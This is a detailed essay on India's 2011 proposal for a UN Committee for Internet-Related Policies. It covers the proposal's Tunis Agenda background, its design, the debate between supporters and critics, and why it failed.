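# India's 2011 Proposal for a UN Committee for Internet-Related Policies as a Precedent for AI Governance

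## What India proposed in 2011, and where the proposal came from

India proposed a UN Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP) to the UN General Assembly on 26 October 2011, but the UN never created it. The committee's main job would have been to develop international policy for the internet. It would have had fifty member governments and advisory groups for business, civil society, technical and academic experts, and international organisations. India said the committee would fulfil an overdue promise that governments had made at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Whether governments had made such a promise depends on a few sentences in the summit's outcome document, the Tunis Agenda.

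### Who ran the internet in 2011

In 2011, a handful of bodies handled the tasks that had to be coordinated across the whole internet, and no single organisation ran it. ICANN, a non-profit corporation based in California, coordinated domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. Regional registries allocated those addresses to network operators. Engineers wrote many of the technical standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone may join.

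The US government's role was narrow, but it was the only government that took part in authorising changes to the root zone file, the domain name system's master list of top-level domains such as .com and .in. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), or WGIG, a panel set up by the UN Secretary-General, listed this first among its high-priority problems, describing it as "unilateral control by the United States Government". The US did not want to give up the role, and SpicyIP's *India proposes new UN body for Internet related policies* (2011), a post on an Indian law blog, quotes its intention to "maintain its historic role".

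American law also applied beyond the root, because companies and non-profits under American jurisdiction ran many of the largest domains. In 2011 US authorities seized the domain name of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site with links to sports streams, although Spanish courts had found that it broke no Spanish law. According to *A Development Agenda in Internet Governance* (2012), by the Indian non-governmental organisation IT for Change, they could do so simply because an entity registered in the US ran .org.

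ICANN's approach is called multistakeholder because companies, civil society and technical experts take part in decisions alongside governments, though advocates of the approach disagree about how equal their roles must be. In an intergovernmental (or multilateral) body, such as the General Assembly, states are the members and make the decisions, though they may consult others. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance who analysed the Indian plan for the Internet Governance Project, described the difference as one of who advises whom. Business and civil society groups develop policy in ICANN while governments sit on an advisory committee, whereas CIRP would have had governments develop policy with everyone else advising. This contrast is slightly too simple, since ICANN's board can also go against its advisory committees, as the blog post *India finds itself in centre of Internet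 governance controversy... Again* (2011) pointed out.

### What the Tunis Agenda left open

Governments did not agree on who should govern the internet at the first World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Geneva in 2003, and asked for a Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) to prepare for the second summit, in Tunis. They were still negotiating just before that summit began. WSIS's *Final Report of Subcommittee A* lists seven full sessions on the internet chapter between 13 and 15 November 2005.

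The result was WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), known as the Tunis Agenda. Paragraph 35 says that policy authority for internet-related public policy issues "is the sovereign right of States". It gives the private sector an important role in technical and economic development, civil society an important role "especially at community level", and intergovernmental organisations a role in helping with coordination. Paragraph 69 introduces "enhanced cooperation", which is meant to let governments play their part in international internet policy "on an equal footing", but excludes day-to-day technical and operational matters that have no impact on such policy.

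The governments never defined enhanced cooperation. They did not decide whether it required a new body. Under paragraph 61, a multilateral process "could envisage creation of a suitable framework or mechanisms, where justified", which is not a commitment to create one. They also did not distinguish policy from daily operations, which is hard to do for the root zone file because adding a domain is a clerical act that can also be a political one. It is also unclear who was supposed to cooperate with whom. Paragraph 69 concerns governments, but paragraph 71 also covers "all stakeholders in their respective roles", and under it "relevant organizations", which nobody listed, were to begin processes of their own.

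Even "equal footing" had two meanings. India used it to mean equality among governments, the most natural reading alongside paragraph 68, which says all governments should have an equal role. But five months before Tunis, the WGIG had used the same phrase for a forum in which all stakeholders would take part as equals, and many multistakeholder advocates continued to use it that way.

The governments defined the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which they created in the same chapter, in much more detail. WSIS gave it a twelve-point mandate and a date for its first meeting, and ruled out any oversight function or binding decisions. The IGF soon had an annual meeting and a secretariat, while enhanced cooperation, the other half of the Tunis compromise, had neither. At a UN consultation in December 2010, speakers disagreed about whether enhanced cooperation had begun. In *Oral Remarks to UN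 DESA Consultations on Enhanced Cooperation*, Graham (2011) spoke for the Internet Society, a non-profit close to the technical community, and pointed to the progress made since the summit. India, Brazil and South Africa, which coordinate their positions in a forum called IBSA, described the same meeting as a long-overdue chance to start.

India later cited eight paragraphs of the Tunis Agenda in support of CIRP. They did not include paragraph 71 or paragraph 55. In paragraph 55, the governments recognised that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively".

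### The four models of 2005

India also relied on the WGIG's report of June 2005. The panel had forty members from governments, business and civil society, who served in a personal capacity. They recommended a discussion forum, which became the IGF, and accepted the principle that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. They also proposed four options for who should make policy and supervise ICANN, without ranking them.

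| Model | New policy body | Business and civil society | ICANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN | Advise the council | Answers to the council, which takes over the US Commerce Department's functions |
| 2 | None; the forum coordinates and makes recommendations | Take a full and equal part in the forum | Continues, perhaps with a stronger governmental advisory committee |
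| 3 | International Internet Council, with governments in the lead | Advise the council | Deals with the council on matters of national interest, under a host-country agreement |
| 4 | Global Internet Policy Council, led by governments | Observe the council; meet governments as equals in a separate forum | Becomes a reformed body linked to the UN and led by the private sector, under a committee that the council appoints |

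India incorrectly told the General Assembly that the contours of CIRP reflected the common elements in all four models. Model 2 opens by stating that no specific oversight organisation is needed, and the only institution all four models share is the forum, which already existed by 2011. Mueller had made this objection for the Internet Governance Project in the autumn of 2011, before CIRP had a name. He was responding to an earlier and milder IBSA sentence that called the models "useful guidelines", which he thought was "false and manipulative". The objection applies more strongly to the wording India chose in October.

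*Where did the mysterious CIRP come from* (2012), by Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, notes that three of the four models sought a new intergovernmental policy body, with everyone else as advisers or observers. That is also correct, and there would be little to dispute if India had claimed three models instead of four. Neither count shows how much support the models had. Mueller went on to argue that the WGIG had proved such designs lacked even a majority, but the WGIG report does not tally who backed each model.

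Judging by its wording, CIRP was roughly Model 1 with additions. Its task of facilitating "treaties, conventions and agreements" comes almost word for word from Model 1, which is also the only model to mention arbitration. The phrase about the "technical and operational functioning" of the internet is from Model 4. Development issues appear in Models 1 and 3. Two of CIRP's seven tasks, crisis management and the protection of human rights, are not among the functions of any of the four models.

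### From a consultation in New York to the General Assembly

The proposal's documented history starts with a meeting the UN held in New York in December 2010, at the request of its Economic and Social Council, while governments were still arguing about WikiLeaks. *Calls At UN For An International Body To Prevent Internet Control* (New, 2010) reported that Brazil wanted an international body through which governments could respond together to attempts to control the internet, and that the US objected to a forum for governments alone. A joint statement by India, Brazil and South Africa (IBSA, 2010) asked for "a formal platform under the U.N" and complained that a single country guaranteed the management of internet names and numbers for all the others. The three governments wanted a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which follows up on WSIS,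 to compare a new body with an existing one, but they did not yet ask for a new organisation.

IT for Change went further at the same consultation. According to Parminder Jeet Singh, it called for a body like CIRP, with a somewhat different name and a different membership. IT for Change's *Enhanced cooperation and global Internet governance* makes the same claim. Both accounts come from the organisation itself, and Singh was defending it against press reports that a small NGO had led Indian diplomats astray. He therefore had reasons to show that the idea was old and public, and perhaps to play down his own part, which he says he is leaving "largely out". Still, he describes a written submission to an open UN meeting, which opponents could easily have checked.

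Brazil's foreign ministry then organised a seminar for the three countries in Rio de Janeiro on 1 and 2 September 2011, with support from the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and a university research centre. IT for Change (2011) wrote a paper for it. The version of that paper dated April 2012 models CIRP on a committee of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. That committee already made internet policy with the help of three advisory groups, and IT for Change asked why the rest of the world should not have such a committee if the OECD countries needed one for themselves. It preferred a new body to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, which it considered too technical and too closed. Its committee would have been open to every UN member. India kept the name, the link to the General Assembly and the advisory groups, but cut the membership to fifty.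 This comparison relies on a version dated six months after India's statement, and only Parminder Jeet Singh's word supports the claim that the 2011 version already proposed CIRP.

At the end of the seminar, IBSA (2011) recommended a new global body within the UN system. Among its tasks, the body would "integrate and oversee" the organisations responsible for the internet's technical functioning, including those that set standards. The officials also set a timetable in which a detailed proposal would go to the IBSA summit in October and could then go to the General Assembly. It is uncertain how far they had planned this in advance. Mueller thought the seminar was really a preparatory conference. According to Parminder Jeet Singh, the organisers had intended no recommendations, officials improvised them in a closing session among governments, and the word "integrate" was included by accident.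 The text is consistent with either account, though the three governments had by then been asking for a formal platform for nine months.

On 18 October the three leaders met in Pretoria and issued IBSA's *Tshwane Declaration* (2011). As Parminder Jeet Singh quotes it, they repeated the urgent need to put enhanced cooperation into practice, noted the Rio recommendations and promised joint follow-up. This fell well short of endorsing a new body. *UNGA Second Committee discusses Internet issues* (2011), a blog by a member of a CSTD working group, described the language as "significantly toned down" after the Rio text caused an uproar at that year's IGF.

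Eight days later India went ahead alone. The member of parliament Dushyant Singh read the proposal to the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, at the General Assembly's 66th session (one often-used history says the 68th). Brazil's delegate spoke at the same meeting and, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 24th meeting* (2012), asked for clearer outputs from the IGF without mentioning a new committee. Parminder Jeet Singh reports having heard that India acted alone because there was no time to prepare a joint statement, and that Indian officials saw the speech as an opening gambit.

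### What the text contained

The fullest source for the design is Dushyant Singh (2011), *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP)*, a speech with a one-page annex. CIRP was to have seven tasks:

1. develop and establish international public policies on internet issues that cut across existing bodies;
2. coordinate and oversee the bodies responsible for the internet's technical and operational functioning, including standards;
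3. facilitate the negotiation of treaties and other agreements;
4. address development issues;
5. promote and protect all human rights, including the right to development;
6. arbitrate and resolve disputes where necessary;
7. manage crises relating to the internet.

The proposal no longer included the verb "integrate", but it kept "oversee", which became its most contested word. The UN's condensed summary record has only "coordinate", but the full speech has both "coordinate" and "oversee".

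The fifty member states would be "chosen/elected" on the basis of equitable geographical representation. India did not specify who would choose them, how long they would serve, or what majority their decisions would require. They would meet in Geneva for two working weeks a year, preferably in May or June, with extra sessions when needed. The secretariat of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, would service the meetings, as it already did for the CSTD.

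Four advisory groups would "assist and advise" the committee: one for civil society, one for the private sector, one for intergovernmental and international organisations, and one for the technical and academic community. Each would organise itself according to agreed principles and meet back to back with the committee so that its advice arrived in time. The committee would also consider the IGF's deliberations and have a Research Wing to supply background papers and analysis. Parminder Jeet Singh considered this arrangement more open to non-governmental participants than any UN policy body at the time, and challenged critics to name a better one.

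The committee's money would come from the regular UN budget and a separate fund drawing on domain registration fees. The second source was odd, because ICANN and the registries collected those fees and the UN had no claim on them. Mueller thought the proposal could mean a new charge on everyone who registers a domain, a contribution from ICANN, or a takeover of ICANN. IT for Change's own paper used more explicit language, which India did not adopt. IT for Change wanted the payments to be compulsory and expected them to follow once political supervision of ICANN had moved to the new body.

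CIRP would report to the General Assembly every year and present recommendations. India asked for an open-ended working group (one that any member state may join) under the CSTD to draft detailed terms of reference and set up the committee within 18 months, by April 2013. The blogger from the CSTD group, who had watched a similar group run out of time on the much less contentious subject of improving the IGF, called the schedule "incredibly optimistic".

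### How a rule on spam would have travelled

Spam is a fair test of how much power this design involved, because the WGIG had found no agreed global definition of it and no global arrangement to make national anti-spam laws effective. Suppose the civil society advisory group wants every state to let its regulator act on complaints from abroad about spam sent from its territory.

The group adopts a recommendation at its annual meeting in Geneva. The annex does not oblige the fifty governments to follow this advice or to explain why they have not. If they like the idea, they ask the Research Wing for a paper and agree on a text during their two-week meeting. That text is also a recommendation, addressed to the General Assembly, which takes it up in the autumn and may pass a resolution. The Assembly can bind members on the UN's own budget, but it cannot change their telecommunications law. Mueller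 wrote for the Internet Governance Project that "Recommendations are not laws", and CIRP would have given the Assembly no more authority over the internet than it already had. The resolution then goes to other international organisations, which may or may not act on it, and a government that dislikes the rule can ignore it without breaking any obligation.

Anything binding would have to come later. A national parliament could pass the rule, which would then bind spammers in that country. Or governments could use CIRP's treaty task to negotiate a convention on spam, which would bind only the states that ratified it. They could have negotiated one without CIRP, but CIRP would have given them a permanent forum and a staff to prepare the drafts.

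The second task may be less reassuring. Suppose the committee had decided instead that registries must suspend the domains spammers use. If "oversee" meant that ICANN had to carry out the committee's decisions, the rule could have applied to holders of .com names everywhere through ICANN's contracts with the registries, without a treaty or a vote in any parliament. India's text does not make clear whether "oversee" meant this.

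## The arguments for and against an intergovernmental committee

CIRP's supporters and critics had more in common than their language suggested. IT for Change and its best-known critics all objected to the US government's special role over ICANN, and most of them accepted that some internet problems lacked an adequate international forum. They disagreed about whether a committee of governments should provide one.

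### The supporters' case

Parminder Jeet Singh defended CIRP to the Indian public in an op-ed for *The Hindu*, *India's proposal will help take the web out of U.S. control* (2012). A day later, he set out the argument step by step for diplomats in Geneva in *Meeting on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues Pertaining to the Internet* (2012).

He began by arguing that some internet questions need global public policy. He thought hardly any informed person would deny this, and cited the US government's own International Strategy for Cyberspace. IT for Change gave tax as one example. A company that sells digital services abroad pays tax in its home country, and the buyer's country struggles to collect any. EU governments had done much to resolve this among themselves, but developing countries belonged to no such arrangement. Another example was consumer protection. Taipei had fined Google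 for selling phone apps without following a local rule on refunds within seven days. IT for Change wanted enough global agreement to make such rules workable, with room for local differences.

Singh then argued that governments should make public policy. He admitted that they often represent their people poorly, especially at the global level, but he thought it wrong to "knock off democracy just because we dont have it well enough yet". He said big companies represent private interests, and asked whether anyone really wanted a representative of Google or Microsoft to vote on policy alongside governments. He thought civil society groups do represent the public interest but would not want an equal part in the final decision, given where their legitimacy comes from. He considered engineers' expertise valuable, but saw making policy as different from making technical decisions. Singh called this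 a "differential role" for each group, and he was willing to depart from the Tunis Agenda's definitions of those roles.

He then argued that others were already making global policy without most of the world. The US government and the large American internet companies had the most power, followed by the rich countries that worked through the OECD and the Council of Europe. ICANN, for example, had approved the .xxx domain over the objections of most governments, but some American companies challenged the decision in a US court under competition law. If they won, ICANN would have to shut the domain down. IT for Change also pointed to the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which limited groups of countries had negotiated and then opened to the rest.

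Singh concluded that every country should participate on equal terms, and that only the UN or a similar body could make this possible. Senthil S of the Free Software Movement of India, quoted in *Who controls the World Wide Web?*, also thought it illegitimate for one powerful country to control the internet and preferred UN bodies, where countries can vote. The article adds that a UN body would have to be free of censorship.

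The claim that a few countries and companies were already making global policy is the best-supported part of this argument. Even Milton Mueller, CIRP's most prominent early critic, granted some of it. He wrote for the Internet Governance Project in September 2011 that India, Brazil and South Africa were "justifiably dissatisfied" because the IGF's leaders had reduced enhanced cooperation to "meaningless happy talk". The argument's conclusion is harder to reconcile with India's design, because India's fifty-member committee, unlike IT for Change's version, would have left out almost three-quarters of the UN's 193 members at any one time.

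### The comparison with the OECD

IT for Change's favourite argument compared the proposed committee to the OECD's internet policy committee, where governments also make the decisions and other groups advise them. According to the EFF, an American digital rights group, business and trade unions have had formal advisory committees at the OECD since 1962, but civil society had to campaign for more than a decade before the Secretary-General backed a formal role for it in 2008. The technical community gained its own committee in January 2009. The NRO, which represents the regional address registries and helped found that committee, describes the job of all four groups as providing "input and advice".

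The advisory groups in India's proposal would have had much the same job as the OECD's, and CIRP would also have drawn on the IGF, which has no counterpart at the OECD. Singh therefore asked why people who happily took part in the OECD's process, and even praised it as multistakeholder, condemned the same structure when developing countries proposed it at the UN. He suspected that they objected to which countries were members.

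He put this question to civil society groups for years, and the best answer came from Tamir Israel of the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, in a mailing-list exchange titled *OECD* (Israel, 2016). Israel did not think the OECD's process was ideal and said it was probably closer to multilateral than most people would like. But the OECD committee's output is not binding, and a document that civil society refuses to endorse loses legitimacy, which Israel called "the only currency it has". He knew of only one policy document that the OECD had adopted over civil society's sustained objections. CIRP, by contrast, would have overseen technical bodies, facilitated treaties and arbitrated disputes, and Israel thought all three tasks implied binding action. An advisory role for civil society might be enough in a body that writes reports, but he did not think it was enough in one with these powers.

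Singh replied that the one document the OECD committee had adopted over civil society's objections, its principles for internet policy-making, was the most important it had produced. He also argued that UN bodies rarely produce binding law, and that other OECD committees have helped to negotiate treaties on bribery and tax. He estimated that CIRP was 80 percent an OECD-style policy body and 20 percent a "problematic oversight role", which he said India had always been willing to discuss.

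The comparison with the OECD is a good answer to anyone who rejected CIRP only because non-governmental groups would have been limited to advising it. CIRP's recommendations would have needed legitimacy as much as the OECD's do, so civil society could have used the same leverage against them. But the comparison does not justify the oversight task, which the OECD committee never had, and it only weakly supports the treaty task, because Israel could not think of any document from the OECD committee that had become a treaty.

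### Governments decide and everyone else advises

Mueller's main objection in late October 2011, again for the Internet Governance Project, was that CIRP would make other stakeholders advisers to governments, reversing the ICANN arrangement, in which governments are the advisers. The annex provides for stakeholders to take part "in their respective roles", which Mueller read as holding them to the Tunis Agenda's narrow definitions. He also doubted that the IGF could remain important alongside CIRP, even though India presented the two as complementary. A news report in the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*, which CircleID quoted, described the plan as a shift to "a purely government-run multilateral body".

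India had anticipated the charge in its speech to the General Assembly, where it denied wanting to "allow Governments to have the last word in regulating the Internet". That denial is hard to reconcile with the annex, under which only governments would be members of the committee.

Singh replied that critics should compare CIRP with institutions that make substantive public policy, not with ICANN, which coordinates technical resources. This was the basis of his claim that no UN policy body gave non-state groups as large a formal role as CIRP would. He invited doubters to suggest the same model to developing countries at the World Trade Organization and see how they reacted.

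CIRP would have been unusually open for a UN committee, but the claim is too strong. In the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and each delegate has a vote on new labour conventions. This also counts against Singh's argument that a company's vote would go past the principles of democracy, since business representatives have voted on labour standards there for about a century. However, their votes do not bind anyone directly, because a convention binds only the states that ratify it.

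### Oversight and fees

Mueller thought the most important ambiguity in the proposal was whether India wanted to take over the existing technical bodies. The task to "coordinate and oversee" them appears in the speech but not in the annex, which describes CIRP's structure in more detail. He suggested that India might have copied the task from the earlier IBSA recommendations and forgotten to update it, or might have assumed that CIRP would have authority over ICANN, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the address registries. If India did want a takeover, he expected the proposal to be "dead on arrival".

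India probably kept the word "oversee" deliberately, since it had revised the phrase by October to drop IBSA's verb "integrate". Singh also defended oversight openly in his op-ed, writing that India was largely comfortable with the existing technical system and wanted only to move American oversight to a body that represented all countries equally. He found it strange that people dismissed this oversight as insignificant when the US exercised it, but raised the alarm when India proposed to share "exactly the same oversight, nothing more nothing less".

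This is a strong reply to anyone who defended the American role. It is weaker against Mueller, who wanted to end American privileges too and described ICANN's governmental committee as a thin cover for them. It also does not match India's wording, which covered all the bodies responsible for the internet's technical functioning, "including global standards setting". As Israel pointed out, that would have included the Internet Engineering Task Force. The US Commerce Department supervised ICANN under a contract, but it did not oversee the task force's standards.

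Singh later played down IT for Change's part in giving the committee oversight of ICANN. He told Israel in 2016 that the organisation had proposed an OECD-style policy body without that role, and that India had added it because it lacked time to design something separate. IT for Change's April 2012 paper does not support this account very well, because it recommends placing oversight within the broader mandate of a new policy body, where the task would meet "relatively less opposition".

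The fee clause made the suspicion worse. Unlike the oversight task, it appears in both the speech and the annex. India said in the speech that the money would mainly pay for CIRP's Research Wing, which is a modest purpose. But Mueller thought the clause could be read as a tax, a donation or a takeover, each with very different consequences, and he called it "very unintelligent" of the proponents to leave the question open.

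Mueller considered that if donations funded CIRP, internet governance could split into two tracks. The existing institutions would continue to make technical decisions by multistakeholder methods, while governments would discuss policy in CIRP, with marginal participation by everyone else. ICANN and the registries might be willing to pay for the second track, since they had surplus funds and a history of spending them on political cover. Governments that resented American and European dominance of ICANN's governmental committee could leave it for CIRP. Mueller found this more interesting than alarming. He concluded that CIRP was not a "lunge for direct regulatory power over the Internet", although in September he had accused the three governments of wanting to control the whole internet.

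The policy and technical tracks would have been hard to keep apart. Singh himself cited the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that on the internet, architecture is policy. If that is right, a committee that made policy for privacy or online trade would soon have wanted technical changes from the engineers, and the engineers' choices would have continued to decide questions that governments considered theirs to decide.

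### Consultation and authoritarian members

Critics also objected to how the three governments had produced the plan. Mueller complained in September that their timetable left no room for hearing from "the people and businesses they propose to regulate". In *India's proposal for a 50 member UN Committee for Internet Related Policies*, a message from the Internet Society's Chennai chapter, Sivasubramanian (2012) similarly complained that the Indian government was acting "without any consultation".

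Singh answered that supporters had been trying to start this discussion for years. IT for Change had held a workshop on an internet convention at the first IGF in 2006. It proposed another, on enhanced cooperation, for the third IGF in 2008, but the organisers refused, although the subject later got a main session with Brazil's help. The organisation's 2010 submission went to the main civil society mailing list and attracted little discussion. This history explains why supporters lost patience, and it weakens any suggestion that the idea was secret. It does not show that India consulted its own companies, engineers or civil society groups before speaking in their name. For the next stage, India requested a working group open to all member states and did not mention seats for anyone else.

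The fear that authoritarian states would use CIRP was probably easier for the public to grasp. Index on Censorship's *India changes its internet governance position* (2012) reported civil society's concern that many of the fifty members would want to control the internet for their own political ends. India had not proposed testing governments' records on free expression, and a rule on geographical balance would not have done so. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN later listed "content", internet freedom and privacy among the issues that needed a platform, and the inclusion of "content" would not have reassured people worried about censorship.

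Singh argued that this objection was a reason to support CIRP, because developing countries wanted some change and CIRP gave them an alternative to the more authoritarian proposals from China and Russia and to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Some critics expected the opposite. In *India proposes Government controlled Internet*, a thread Sivasubramanian began on the mailing list of ICANN's user community, Salanieta Tamanikaiwaimaro predicted that if the UN ever accepted the plan, it would hand the work to the ITU, whose working group on internet policy admitted only governments. Both were guesses about how other governments would behave, so no wording in the annex could have settled which was right.

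### Coordination without a central body

Some Indian critics rejected CIRP without defending the existing system. The Internet Democracy Project, a civil society group, thought that governments sometimes need to coordinate more closely to protect the rights of internet users. But it objected in *The global Internet governance architecture* that every proposal under discussion, including those that favoured the IGF, would make one body the clearing house for all global internet policy.

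Anja Kovacs, in *A third way?*, explained why the group objected to this. She described the internet as a space where many different issues arise, and thought it a mistake to treat it as a single issue. Privacy, multilingual access and cybersecurity need different experts, and no single body could have enough of them. She proposed separate networks for separate problems. Each would include participants from every region and stakeholder group, and no group or region could determine the outcome without the others. The IGF would track this work and gather comments on it, but would not make the decisions. Work on easier subjects could then proceed without waiting for agreement on the hard ones.

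Kovacs (2013), in *Is India reviving its proposal for a multilateral UN body*, used privacy to illustrate an alternative to India's approach. Governments, companies, engineers and civil society organisations would first work out together which parts of the problem needed global rules. They might collect good practices themselves and conclude that protecting individuals required a treaty. They could then pass the negotiation to the UN Human Rights Council, where governments would take over, but only after all the groups had broadly agreed on this course. India's approach required agreement only among governments, which Kovacs thought would leave internet policy more exposed to their geopolitical quarrels.

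She also disagreed with Singh about fixed roles. In *Our submission to the CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation*, she argued that civil society may represent a marginalised group in one process, supply expertise in another and act as a watchdog in a third. Her best example was people whose internet use is monitored by a foreign government. That government has little reason to defend them, and their own may not do so either.

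This model's weakness is that a rule against any group deciding alone can allow every group to block a decision. A company that benefits from the absence of rules could withhold its agreement indefinitely, and so could the US. Kovacs did not say what would happen then. She did answer the objection that poorer countries could not afford to follow so many separate processes. She argued that they stayed away mainly because the existing meetings mixed too many subjects and rarely dealt with their priorities. But in the same submission she listed the cost of travelling to meetings, most of them in rich countries, as a major barrier for civil society groups from the Global South. More processes would have raised that cost, at least for groups that needed to attend several.

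Pranesh Prakash (2012), of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, was closer to supporting CIRP. He thought the status quo was unsatisfactory because the world had forums for discussing internet policy but none for resolving problems, and that a single UN body might stop less open UN agencies from making rules on their own. But India had listed CIRP's tasks without limiting its powers, and nothing in the proposal indicated that the committee would heed its advisers. If India fixed these faults, he wrote, people should welcome the committee. He did not expect too much of it, since governments give up sovereignty reluctantly and the US regularly ignored rulings by the International Court of Justice. He also reminded CIRP's opponents that multistakeholderism is only a process and cannot settle when a government may block a website.

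### What the disagreement came down to

Singh and Kovacs both wanted many groups to contribute to a privacy treaty, and both would have left the final negotiation to governments. They disagreed about who may decide that a treaty is needed. Singh thought governments had that right because they represent the public, however imperfectly. Kovacs thought governments should first need the agreement of the other groups.

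Whether an advisory role gives other groups enough participation depends on what happens when the committee ignores their advice. CIRP could have ignored it without giving reasons. Requiring the committee to reply publicly to its advisers and publish their dissent with its recommendation would have met part of Prakash's objection while leaving the decision with governments, as Singh wanted. It would not have satisfied Kovacs, who made the other groups' agreement a condition of going ahead.

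Mueller was right that CIRP's recommendations would not have been law, but IT for Change's paper gives critics some reason to worry that a committee that only recommends could grow into one that controls. The paper presents a committee of the General Assembly as a "more humble start" and proposes that it convene negotiations on a framework convention for the internet. The convention would then have settled the "final shape, mandate, powers, etc." of a permanent body. Governments would have had to ratify any such convention, so the committee could not have given itself more power. India did not mention a framework convention in its proposal, but CIRP's treaty task would have allowed the committee to begin work on one.

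## Why the proposal failed, and what followed it

CIRP never came to a vote. India lost its two partners before it presented the proposal, and a year later its own ministers were distancing themselves from it. But the demand for an intergovernmental body for internet policy continued after the proposal failed. Governments argued about it in two UN working groups and again at the WSIS review of December 2025, without creating one.

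### How India backed away

The plan first met opposition at the IGF in Nairobi in late September 2011, when it was still a joint recommendation by India, Brazil and South Africa. Intellectual Property Watch's *Proposal For New UN Internet Governance Body Meets Resistance* reported that most delegates disliked it, including those from governments, companies and civil society. The technical community was outraged that the three governments wanted to oversee standards bodies as well as ICANN. Patrik Fältström, an engineer at Cisco, asked whether governments really wanted to allocate parameters for TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, and told them they could call him and take over the job. The Brazilian diplomat Romulo Neves tried to win the engineers back by suggesting that they could simply report to governments at the IGF once a year, and that clearer IGF outcomes and a more accountable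 ICANN "might do the job".

Abraham, Batra and colleagues conclude in *India's Contribution to Internet Governance Debates* that the attacks on the proposal in Nairobi forced Brazil and South Africa to reconsider, which left India to present CIRP alone. This explains Brazil's milder request at the General Assembly better than a shortage of time, the reason Parminder Jeet Singh had heard.

The Indian government first discussed the proposal with business and civil society together on 19 September 2012, almost eleven months after the speech, at a panel held by FICCI, an Indian industry federation. According to Index on Censorship's *India discusses proposals to regulate the internet* (2012), A. Gopinathan, India's former ambassador to the UN in Geneva, defended CIRP, but angry speakers almost drowned him out. The member of parliament Rajeev Chandrasekhar called it "a solution in search of a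 problem". People laughed at the claim that a committee that met for two weeks a year would act quickly. Many speakers urged the government to withdraw the proposal, or to revise it after consulting the public.

CIRP had some support at FICCI's event. Firstpost's archived report *India's Position On UN-CIRP Sparks Debate* (2017) quotes Nitin Desai, who had chaired the IGF's advisory group, as saying that threats to national security made a regulatory body necessary. Dr Govind, an official from the electronics department, wanted a global mechanism that would leave out the internet's technical functions, which amounted to CIRP without its most contested task. FICCI admitted that the communications minister had encouraged it to hold the event.

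Ministers soon changed their tone. Sachin Pilot, the junior telecoms minister, told a conference in Budapest in early October that India was moving away from control of the internet by governments or intergovernmental bodies. He later told Index on Censorship that the government had decided to "nuance" its position. At the IGF in Baku in November, the communications minister, Kapil Sibal, endorsed a multistakeholder approach and argued that the word "governance" had no relevance in cyberspace.

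In December 2012, states met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty, and Russia and its allies tried to bring the internet under the ITU's remit. India did not sign the revised treaty, saying it needed time to consider the changes, although Abraham and colleagues write that it opposed the treaty at the final vote. India's decision not to sign is weak evidence of a retreat from CIRP, since IT for Change had also wanted to keep internet policy out of the ITU. India's telecoms department favoured some regulation, having gone to Dubai to ask states to supervise telecoms companies more closely and harmonise their laws.

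### Two ministries with two positions

Pilot and Sibal belonged to the communications ministry, but CIRP came from the foreign ministry. Abraham and colleagues tracked India's statements across meetings and found that the foreign ministry usually spoke for India at the General Assembly and in talks on enhanced cooperation, while the communications ministry went to the IGF and the ITU. Anja Kovacs told them that the communications ministry regularly dealt with a wide range of groups, whereas geopolitics had more influence on the foreign ministry.

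In 2013 the foreign ministry told a UN working group that it still wanted a multilateral mechanism in which governments would make policy after consulting everyone else. Its negotiator, B.N. Reddy, argued that other groups could help prepare policy but would not be accountable for the results.

India took the same view to NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo in April 2014 at which governments, companies, engineers and civil society negotiated a joint statement on internet governance. Kovacs (2014) reports in *Is a reconciliation of multistakeholderism and multilateralism in internet governance possible?* that India asked for a sentence recognising policy authority as the sovereign right of states, did not get it, and declined to join the consensus. India also wanted an international legal framework covering every institution that manages the internet. Kovacs thought this went beyond CIRP,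 where treaties had been only one task among several. Brazil, the host, now supported a mixture of multistakeholder and multilateral processes. According to press reports that Kovacs cites, India's two ministries had not consulted each other before the conference.

They moved closer later that year, mostly because the communications ministry shifted its position. At the 2014 IGF, its representative said that every group should be consulted on cybersecurity but that governments must act. At an ITU conference in Busan, the telecoms department proposed studying a new system for allocating names and numbers that would allow the location of every internet address to be identified at all times. This proposal was more specific and more intrusive than anything in CIRP.

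### A working group that included everyone

In December 2012 the General Assembly requested a Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation under the CSTD. India had wanted a CSTD working group to draft CIRP's terms of reference, but this one had to study what the Tunis Agenda required and recommend how to carry it out. It worked by consensus and had 22 governments and 20 other members, five each from business, civil society, the technical and academic community, and international organisations.

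The group met four times between May 2013 and May 2014. *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (Major, 2014), the chair's presentation, reports that a questionnaire of 18 questions brought in about a thousand pages of replies, which mentioned 483 public policy issues. The members cut these to just over 200 and later sorted them into 24 areas to find out which issues no existing institution dealt with. By the end they still disagreed about whether enhanced cooperation had begun and whether it needed a new body.

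The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Draft recommendations WGEC 2013-14* (2014) shows that governments and civil society members were on both sides of these disagreements. Parminder Jeet Singh, a civil society member, proposed a UN body open to all states, and Saudi Arabia also wanted a new body within the UN family. Avri Doria and three colleagues, two of whom came from civil society groups, wrote that new mechanisms appear when people need them and that nobody had to create a central one. Mexico suggested using existing mechanisms and ruled out a new body. The texts the group agreed on were much vaguer. In one, the group encouraged everyone to keep discussing internet policy in an open and inclusive way. Digital Watch's *CSTD WG on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)* (2014) records that the last meeting closed without recommendations.

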